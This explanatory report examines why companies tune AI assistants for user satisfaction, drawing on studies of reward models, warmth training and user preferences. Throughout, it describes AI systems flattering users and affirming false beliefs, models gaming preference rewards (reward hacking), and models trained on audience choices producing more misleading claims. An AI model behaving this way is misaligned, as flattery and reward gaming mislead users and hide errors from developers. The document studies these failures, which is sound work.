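# Why firms adopt satisfaction-optimized AI despite known accuracy costs

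## What does it mean to tune an AI assistant for satisfaction, and who decides?

The companies behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok can change how the assistants answer, often to make people like the answers more. A satisfaction-optimized assistant is one that a company has trained, selected or configured to raise user approval, return visits or customer-satisfaction scores. This tuning can have an accuracy cost, meaning a rise in wrong or misleading answers that comes with a change made to please users.

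Research on organizations offers three explanations for why firms adopt satisfaction-optimized AI even when they know it is less accurate. Managers may rely on what they can easily count and come to treat the count as the goal. Firms may imitate one another, whether or not the imitation improves the product. A firm may also adopt a written policy on honesty that does not govern what it does. The premise is disputed, since there is some evidence that users do not want more agreement and that models are not becoming more agreeable. Judging these claims takes some knowledge of how a company makes an assistant and where in that process user approval counts.

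### How a company makes an assistant

The company that trains an AI model, called the developer, starts with a base model, a large neural network that has learned from a vast collection of writing to predict the next piece of text. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists the sources for one such model as public internet data, data from third parties, data from users or contractors, and data that xAI generated itself. A base model can continue a sentence plausibly, but it does not reliably behave like an assistant and may respond to a question with more questions.

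The developer then fine-tunes the base model on example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these as ideal responses written by people or existing models. After training on enough of them, the model answers in the same way.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training software makes high-rated responses more likely and low-rated ones less likely. The score is called the reward signal, and developers use several at once. OpenAI's signals include whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules for model behavior, and liked by users. Each signal has a weight, so someone at the company has to choose a number that partly determines how much user approval counts.

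For some tasks a program can compute the reward. It checks whether a mathematical answer matches or whether a piece of code passes its tests, and it returns the same score every time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such verifiable rewards wherever a developer can get them, but concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly falls outside their reach. There the developer trains a second model, a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The usual method shows people two answers to the same prompt, records which one they choose, and fits a score *r* to each answer so that

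P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores should each be chosen half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher should be chosen about 73 percent of the time. The formula has no term for truth, so an error does not lower an answer's score if the people choosing cannot recognize it or do not mind it.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that verifiable rewards are now the standard, whereas earlier models relied mostly on human preferences. One reason for the change is that, in the paper's experiments, training against a preference model alone kept raising that model's score while results on outside benchmarks fell, a failure researchers call reward hacking. The change limits the role of approval in mathematics and coding, but limits it much less in advice, feedback on a draft or a conversation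 about a worry, where responses can't be checked against a known answer.

The people who choose between answers are often paid annotators working from guidelines. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used feedback from users instead. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart emoji on a response. They then trained three versions of an assistant, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts.

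In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7 percent at the lower weight and by 28 percent at the higher one. Users leave a heart on about one message in a thousand, so the larger gain means roughly 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10. The average helpfulness score, which came from a separate reward model built on annotators' judgments, fell by 4 percent and 16 percent respectively. That score doesn't measure accuracy, but its fall shows that putting weight on approval can reduce something else the developer wants.

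### Other places where approval enters

Some developers now have another AI model do the rating, using written criteria. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether such criteria can favor agreement. They trained a small model using criteria that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, and compared it with one trained using criteria that played those values down. Stressing the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The effect was modest, and the team had picked values likely to produce it. When values were chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

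Developers also select for approval when they release whichever version users like better, even if approval had no weight in training. Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated tests, hands-on sessions with expert staff, safety evaluations and finally A/B tests, which compare two versions by giving them to random groups of users. The A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. In November 2025, xAI similarly spent two weeks serving early builds of a new model to a growing share of its users without announcing them. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that the new model won 64.78 percent of blind comparisons with the old one.

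Han and colleagues suggested predicted user hearts as a test that a model should pass before release. Across ten earlier models, their reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users later left. They wanted factuality and safety checks as well, because the score mainly captures positive tone.

Every assistant also has a default personality, the manner it uses unless someone asks for another. In February 2025 OpenAI described its default as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Two months later it adjusted that personality in an update to GPT‑4o. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published by OpenAI, says the company withdrew the update within days because the result was "overly flattering or agreeable".

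After release, a business that builds on the model can add standing instructions, such as to keep customers upbeat, keep answers short, or avoid arguing about refunds. Users can add their own instructions, and many assistants also draw on a stored profile of the user. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, the largest effect in their study from any stage after training.

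### Satisfaction, engagement, benefit and warmth

Discussions of "satisfaction" often conflate four things that a company can raise separately. In the narrow sense, satisfaction is a user's approval of one answer at the time, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, or a win in a side-by-side comparison. Engagement is what users do over days and weeks, such as how long they stay and whether they come back.

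Satisfaction and engagement correlate, but tuning for satisfaction can also cut conversations short. In Meta's data, a ten-point rise in the share of first-day responses with a heart went with 8 percent higher odds that a new user would still be active in the second week. But users tend to leave a heart as they close a conversation, and the version that Han and colleagues tuned hardest for hearts received more of them partly by saying goodbye more often. It used the word "bye" in 2.8 percent of its messages, against 0.72 percent at baseline, and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

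Long-term benefit is whether the user ends up better off for having asked, which a feedback button can't record. OpenAI states in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to what is useful. Return visits measure engagement as a proxy for benefit, and a flattering assistant might also do well on that measure.

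OpenAI took a clearer position in October 2026, when it revised the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage in which OpenAI criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The company wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, but without overruling the user's decision.

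An assistant can keep a warm tone while telling someone that they are wrong. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), the assistants had identical instructions on tone and style, and differed only in whether they affirmed the participant's views, stayed neutral or, in two of the studies, challenged them.

### Accuracy and sycophancy

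An answer is accurate when its claims are true and it leaves the user with a correct picture. An answer with no false sentences can still mislead by leaving out inconvenient facts. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when the facts do not warrant it. It can make answers less accurate, but a model can also invent facts that nobody suggested to it.

Grok 4.1, the model that won those blind comparisons, seems to have become more sycophantic while making fewer factual errors. xAI ran a test in which a user asks a factual question and hints at a wrong answer, for instance that the remaining element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen (it is hydrogen). Grok 4 gave a sycophantic answer at a rate of 0.07. The rates for the two configurations of Grok 4.1 were 0.19 and 0.23, although xAI had trained it to be less sycophantic. In the same release, xAI announced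 fewer factual errors on information-seeking questions, measured against a different earlier model, Grok 4 Fast. Whether Grok 4.1 was "less accurate" therefore depends on the test.

Researchers do not agree on what sycophancy covers. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces one popular definition, giving responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones, to a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues. That definition works for factual questions but poorly for something like a quarrel with a sister, where there may be no fact to match. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviors in them by whether the assistant defers to the user's position or flatters the user as a person. They also separated open sycophancy from the kind expressed through framing, tone and omission. Forty-four of the papers dealt with openly giving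 in on checkable claims, while only one dealt with implicit deference to the user's abilities or character.

The same team surveyed 106 experts. About 94 percent called sycophancy a significant problem, but the experts disagreed widely about which behaviors qualify. This disagreement affects product comparisons. One benchmark that Ye and colleagues discuss ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while another ranks it as the least.

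Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not in itself a fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. Similarly, *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) looks for agreement that displaces independent judgment. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, identified five ways of measuring sycophancy but found that none of the studies they reviewed had asked how people perceive it.

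### Developers and deployers

Two kinds of company make these choices. The developer trains the model, sets the reward weights, runs the A/B tests and chooses the default personality. The deployer buys the model and configures it for its staff or customers. In its documents, OpenAI confusingly calls deployers "developers", a word that AI policy writing generally reserves for the company that trains the model.

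Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes how OpenAI divides authority. The company sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, deployers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. When OpenAI published the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, it said that deployers and users can override most of the guidelines. Mowshowitz found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged in the 2026 revision.

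At a developer, the teams that train and release models typically make the decision. At a deployer, it tends to fall to managers in product, IT or customer service, who choose a supplier, write the instructions and decide which scores to watch. These managers work with limited information. OpenAI's account of its training lists the reward signals but not their weights, so a bank or a retailer cannot tell from it how much approval shaped the model it is buying. Sometimes one company is both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT and Meta is with Meta AI.

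Suppose a customer tells an investment app's assistant that her fund fell by half last year and rose by half this year, so she is back where she started. One version of the assistant corrects her, explaining that $10,000 would have dropped to $5,000 and then recovered to only $7,500, a 25% loss. Another version tells her she is right and that holding on through a bad year took nerve. Customers give the second version more thumbs-ups. Its reply could result from the developer's reward weights or from the app owner's instruction to keep customers upbeat. If both companies judge the versions by thumbs-ups alone, they will keep the one that gives the wrong answer.

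## Does tuning for satisfaction make assistants less accurate?

Tuning for satisfaction can make assistants less accurate. In experiments, training assistants to sound warmer made them less accurate, and training models to win over an audience made them produce more false statements. The loss varies widely between models and methods, and some kinds of tuning avoid most of it. None of the experiments below trained a commercial assistant on its own users' ratings and then measured its factual accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about that practice.

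### Training models to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a friendlier manner alone makes models less accurate. They took 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the assistant's responses in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b on the rewritten responses. Human raters confirmed that the new versions sounded warmer.

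The team gave each original model and its warm version the same 500 trivia questions, 500 questions that invite a common misconception, 500 medical exam questions reworded as chat messages about a relative, and 125 prompts that test whether a model will promote conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the team checked a sample of its marks against human judgments.

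The original models got between 4 and 35 percent of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on the misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the team put the average rise at 7.43 points. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper (2026), most models will confirm that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warm one might reply that "it’s fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

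The gap in error rates between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 points when they expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. Ibrahim and colleagues measured this by adding to each question a sentence about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the model, or how much was at stake. They also tested questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it is probably London. Warm models' error rates were then 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion.

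Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so the team looked for other causes of the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but after adjusting for length, their error rate was still 6.99 points higher. In the most informative check, the team retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. Error rates in these cold versions ranged from 3 points above the originals to 13 points below. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also reduced accuracy, but the drop was smaller and less consistent.

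### Percentages and percentage points

The paper's abstract reports a rise in error rates of 10 to 30 percentage points, a larger figure than any of these averages. No task average reaches 10, and the average gap is only 12.1 even when emotion is combined with a false belief. The range seems to describe the worst-affected combinations of model, task and context. The better figure for the typical effect is 7.43 points.

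Press coverage also confused different ways of measuring the change in accuracy. If a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and its warm version gets 27 wrong, the error rate has risen by 7 percentage points, the number of errors has risen by 35 percent, and the number of correct answers has fallen by about 9 percent, from 80 to 73. In the experiment, the average relative increase in errors was 60.3 percent, and the largest relative increases came on tasks where the original models made few errors.

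Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote in their university's press release that warmth training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". Neuroscience News' *“Warm” AI Chatbots Are More Likely to Lie* described warm chatbots as 10 to 30 percent more likely to make factual errors, which understates the average relative increase. Cherwell's *Oxford study warns ‘friendly’ AI chatbots are more likely to mislead users* (2026) kept the figures in percentage points but said the 10-to-30 range held for every model and task, which the task averages rule out.

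### Why training on preferences can reward agreement

Warmth training differs from training on approval. Ibrahim and colleagues had their models imitate friendly examples, without using people's ratings. Developers train on approval when they train a reward model on people's choices between answers, as the previous section described. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) is the classic study of what those choices reward. It was first released in October 2023 by a team largely at Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

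"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data, where a person had chosen the better answer in each pair. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, although even the largest effect was only about six percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. Training on such data therefore pushes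 a model toward both truth and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used 266 misconceptions to test whether persuasive but false answers are preferred to accurate ones. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 percent of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and they were judging someone else's mistake instead of their own.

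As Claude 2 was trained with reinforcement learning against a preference model, it gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated more of their mistakes. Yet using the same preference model to pick the best of several answers from an earlier Claude reduced some kinds of sycophancy. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes agreement more common. In their idealized version, training does not invent new answers. It changes the probability of each answer the model could already have given:

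new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

β stands for how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. Agreement with a false belief increases exactly when e^(β × reward) is higher, on average, for answers that agree than for answers that correct the belief. Suppose β is 1 and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7. This does far more harm if the model already often gave both kinds of answer. A model that used to agree 40 percent of the time will agree 64 percent of the time, while one that agreed 1 percent of the time will reach only about 2.7 percent.

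Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards often favored agreement. They also derived a penalty on agreeing answers that is just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common.

More recent work suggests that preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training, and ran three sycophancy tests on each copy. After being trained to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

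One of the largest later increases in agreement with users came after a training stage that had no obvious connection with approval. The model OLMo 3 agreed with users' stated opinions 79.6 percent of the time after imitating examples and 81.8 percent after preference training. The figure rose to 93.5 percent after a final stage that rewarded only verifiably correct answers.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may matter more than users' tastes. That would make it harder to blame sycophancy on what customers want. But their models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the result may not carry over to a company that gives significant weight to thumbs-ups from its own users.

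### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer to commercial practice by training models on what an audience chose. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

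The audience saw only the messages, so it had no product description or article to check them against. GPT-4o later compared the messages with the source material and flagged false or misleading claims. These are the results for the second version:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
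| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate while also winning more often, so greater success with an audience does not always reduce accuracy.

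The paper's abstract makes the pattern look more dramatic. The 188.6 percent rise in disinformation it reports is Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of social media posts. It also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different versions of the training. The rise in deceptive marketing amounts to three or four more misleading pitches among 1,024 products.

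In a separate test, human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. El and Zou did not repeat the election and social media tests with human audiences.

### Can an assistant be warm and accurate?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to the warmth experiment in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt its training set at about ten times the size and added a control that the original lacked, in which they trained models on the same kind of conversations without changing the assistant's tone. These neutral models also lost accuracy. On the misconception questions, Llama-8b's accuracy fell by 9 points after either neutral or warm training. On trivia, a DeepSeek model's accuracy fell by 14 points after neutral training and 5 points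 after warm training.

This result is hard to reconcile with that of the cold-trained models, whose accuracy had stayed about the same on similar conversations. Size may explain the difference. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned models of about 8 billion parameters, while the three models in the cold control were all much larger. Llama-8b was also the only model in the earlier experiment to lose general knowledge. Fine-tuning of any kind may damage small models, while warmth may cause more of the harm in large ones. Neither team ran both controls on the same models, so this explanation is a guess.

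Shi and colleagues then trained on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tasks the models would face. Even the uniformly warm versions lost no more than 3 points on trivia, misconceptions or medical exam questions. Some of the examples came from the training portions of the same tests, which probably helped. The warm versions still scored 9 to 23 points lower on an honesty test, which checks whether a model will contradict what it otherwise treats as true when a prompt pressures it to. Matching the tone to the subject worked better, with small losses in two models and a 20-point gain in the third.

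The team also tried changing only the instructions. Telling the models to put accuracy first and warmth second slightly raised the rated empathy of their counseling answers on a five-point scale, from 3.67 to 3.79 for GPT-4o-mini and from 3.47 to 3.78 for Llama-8b. Their scores on trivia, misconceptions and medical exam questions stayed level or improved. Telling them to put emotional connection above everything else raised empathy to about 4.7, but lowered scores on the misconception questions by nearly 7 points for Llama-8b and about 1 point for GPT-4o-mini.

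One of their trials resembles satisfaction tuning more closely, because it used reinforcement learning with a reward centered on empathy. The model's counseling score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its accuracy on trivia fell from 35 to 29 percent and its honesty score from 26 to 20 percent. The AI judge that set the reward also rated accuracy, but it had no reference answers to check against. This was a single run on one small model, so the result is suggestive at most.

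All five models in the warmth experiment date from 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since. *FIGS* (September 2026), a sycophancy test, covers eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Under an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic, and about a third of those failures were severe. An instruction to prioritize accuracy reduced sycophancy in every model. It also made seven of the eight more likely to respond coldly to users who deserved support, and about half of these new failures were severe. On a smaller set of conversations, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still made two of four assistants colder.

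Newer models are still sycophantic, and a company that corrects for this with a simple instruction may lose some of the warmth its customers like. *FIGS* does not show how many factual errors this sycophancy causes. For a business deciding whether to buy an assistant, the relevant comparison is with having no assistant at all, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that a mildly sycophantic one still improved people's accuracy.

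### When the cost became public knowledge

The public record shows the latest date by which firms could have known of an accuracy cost, though their own tests could have revealed it earlier. In September 2021, Ajeya Cotra warned in a blog post that training on human judgments could produce wrong answers that appeal to evaluators. Perez and colleagues demonstrated sycophancy in 2022, using multiple-choice tests in which users introduced themselves and their opinions.

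The evidence became much harder for developers to overlook in October 2023, when Sharma and colleagues documented wrong answers in products from three leading companies and showed that preference data could reward agreement. The problem became familiar outside the research community when OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

Evidence about warmth came later, when Ibrahim and colleagues released a version of their paper in 2025. *Nature* published it on 29 April 2026. El and Zou's results on competing for an audience appeared in October 2025.

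A developer that tuned for approval in early 2022 was therefore taking a risk that others had suggested but barely tested. By the end of 2023, it could consult published evidence that approval could favor wrong answers, but it had no estimate of how many errors the tuning would add to its own product. A business that gave its assistant a warmer personality in 2024 had less warning, because direct evidence on warmth appeared only a year later. Even in late 2026, it could cite Shi and colleagues to argue that the training method was to blame.

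## Do users prefer assistants that agree with them?

Users tend to prefer an assistant that takes their side over one that tells them they were wrong. But making an already agreeable assistant even more agreeable doesn't seem to please them, at least when they want help with a practical decision. The commercial explanation for satisfaction tuning depends on how these findings fit together, because it assumes that a company would risk losing customers if its assistant stopped agreeing with them. If customers don't reward agreement, companies must have another reason to keep it.

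### Agreement in personal conflicts

The best-known evidence that users like sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI models with human advisers, then tested how agreement affects the person who receives it.

For the comparison, the team collected 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the writer behaved badly. Readers had judged the writer wrong in all 2,000 posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. In one post, the writer had left bags of trash hanging from a branch in a park with no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are expected to take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention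 to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply about it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as justified for half of them and as unjustified for the rest.

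After the live chats, people whose chatbot had sided with them rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people whose chatbot had not. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined disputes, about 75 percent of participants who read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault in a message to the other person, compared with 50 percent of those who read a supportive one.

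Participants also liked the supportive chatbot more. In the live chats, they rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9 percent more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13 percent higher. They described it as objective or unbiased about as often as the critical chatbot, so some may have preferred it because they wanted an impartial verdict and mistakenly believed they had received one.

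Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot in their experiments because, they explain, people often took neutral answers as approval. Their results therefore show that people prefer support to condemnation, which is unsurprising, but they don't show that people prefer support to a balanced answer.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a study in which 500 people discussed a personal matter with a supportive, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels and in random order. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6 percent chose the supportive one, far more than chose either of the others, while 45 percent preferred one of the two less agreeable chatbots. People who chose the supportive chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas those who chose the challenging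 one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice.

### Is it 49 percent or 49 percentage points?

Cheng and colleagues write that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* similarly reports that a chatbot is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm a user's point of view. The 49 is a difference in percentage points, and the relative difference is much larger.

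On the advice questions, human advisers affirmed the person's actions in 39 percent of the replies that took a clear position. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report rates of 77 to 94 percent for the models. These average about 87 percent, which is 48 percentage points above the human rate and more than twice as high. For the Reddit posts, the human rate is zero by design, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. The figure of 49 is probably the average of the results from the three sets of questions, which were 48, 51 and 47. The 47 is the rate at which models endorsed harmful acts, with no human rate for comparison.

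These rates also exclude replies that took no clear position, which were the majority for both humans and models. By the preprint's counts, GPT-4o explicitly approved of the person's actions in about 19 percent of all its replies, compared with 12 percent for humans. The larger difference was in disapproval, which humans expressed explicitly in 19 percent of replies and GPT-4o in only 2 percent.

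### Agreement in practical decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested a different kind of conversation. They gave each of 1,510 people ten tasks from a set of 30, most with real money at stake. The tasks included estimating a tax bill, dividing savings between a safe account and a stock fund, and deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger.

Participants first said which way they were leaning. On some tasks they then decided alone, and on others they chatted for about three minutes with one of two chatbots before deciding. The baseline chatbot imitated ordinary consumer products. The more sycophantic one differed only in having an added instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Each participant experienced all three conditions. Half of the chats used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2.

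The baseline chatbot was already sycophantic. About 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more sycophantic version. To see whether this pushed people further in the direction they were already leaning, Conlon and Schwardmann estimated

choice = α + β₀·Up + β₁·Chat·Up + β₂·Chat·Down

Up is 1 for people who leaned toward the higher option, such as sending more money, and Down is 1 for people who leaned toward the lower one. Chat is 1 for people who talked to the chatbot. β₁ − β₂ is positive if chatting moves the two groups further apart and negative if it moves them closer together.

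For the baseline chatbot, β₁ was −0.113 and β₂ was 0.103, measured in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chatbot. The two groups therefore moved 0.22 standard deviations closer together. They were about 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chatbot, so the conversation closed roughly a fifth of the gap. The groups moved closer together in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the effect was statistically significant in only ten. On tasks with a correct answer, participants' errors were also 0.12 standard deviations smaller.

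Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent predicted the opposite, that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further toward their initial leanings. The likely explanation for the result is that the baseline chatbot still raised points people had overlooked, even though it favored their side.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, the two groups moved only 0.03 standard deviations closer, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The extra agreement cancelled most of the advice's influence. This chatbot also reduced errors less than the baseline did, though the difference was not always statistically significant, and it made people more certain of their answers.

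Participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. On five-point scales with average ratings of about 3.5, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant. Their choice had a real consequence, because the experimenters carried it out for a random 1 percent of participants.

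These differences are tiny. Using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o raised usefulness by 0.18 points and requests for the same chatbot by more than 5 percentage points. A company that wanted higher ratings on such tasks would gain more from a better model than from changing how agreeable it is. But a company that watched only its ratings might barely notice that the extra sycophancy had lowered them, even though the advice had lost most of its effect on decisions.

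### Are assistants becoming more agreeable?

If users rewarded ever more agreement, competing companies might make each new model more agreeable than the last. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this pattern by sending 60 standard opening messages, covering both leanings on all 30 tasks, to 54 other models from eight companies. They measured the share of considerations in each model's first response that supported the user.

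All 54 models supported the user's leaning more than they opposed it. About 65 percent were less sycophantic than the experiment's baseline chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as its more sycophantic version, which participants liked slightly less. A few of the earliest models were less sycophantic than later ones, but from 2024 onward the upward trend was small and not statistically significant. Even if that trend were real, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the more sycophantic version.

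This is good evidence against a rapid rise in one kind of sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about how models respond to quarrels, requests for feedback on writing, or objections to their first answer. The researchers also queried the models through the interface that programmers use, with their own instructions, so the results may not match what people see in a company's app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) examines this problem. Conlon and Schwardmann did collect some responses from the ChatGPT app, but not from other companies' apps.

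A stable level of agreement could still reflect what customers want, if companies have already found the level customers like best. Conlon and Schwardmann consider this consistent with their results. Approval data also seems to favor agreement on personal matters. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which tests how models protect a user's self-image, found that the preference datasets used in training implicitly reward sycophantic answers.

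Those datasets may not be the main source of the agreement, though. The three small models that Yang and colleagues studied had acquired most of their sycophancy before preference training, which changed their scores on the *ELEPHANT* test by at most about 4 points, raising one and lowering two.

### How both sets of results could hold

The experiments may have had different results because they tested different levels of agreement. Cheng and colleagues' supportive chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did, and people preferred it to one that condemned them. Conlon and Schwardmann started from roughly that level of agreement and increased it, and people's ratings fell slightly. Satisfaction could therefore rise with agreement up to about the level of today's assistants, then level off or decline.

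How much users prefer agreement probably also depends on the subject. Someone estimating a tax bill loses money by getting it wrong and has little pride at stake, while someone describing a fight with a partner may want to hear that they behaved well. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people were more eager to consult a chatbot on tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones. The researchers caution that sycophancy may have stronger effects where a person's identity or ego is involved. A companion app might therefore have to agree with users more than tax software does to get the best ratings.

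The preference for agreement may also differ between people. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. Many users found the flattery irritating or stopped trusting the answers. One tested the chatbot with deliberately weak business ideas and complained that it supported them all. Others, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought out affirmation and found it helpful. These accounts can't show how common each reaction is, because the team searched for words associated with sycophancy and people who post about a product are unlikely to be typical customers. But they show that a company can anger some customers by keeping an agreeable style and others by removing it, as OpenAI found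 when users protested over GPT-5 and the retirement of GPT-4o.

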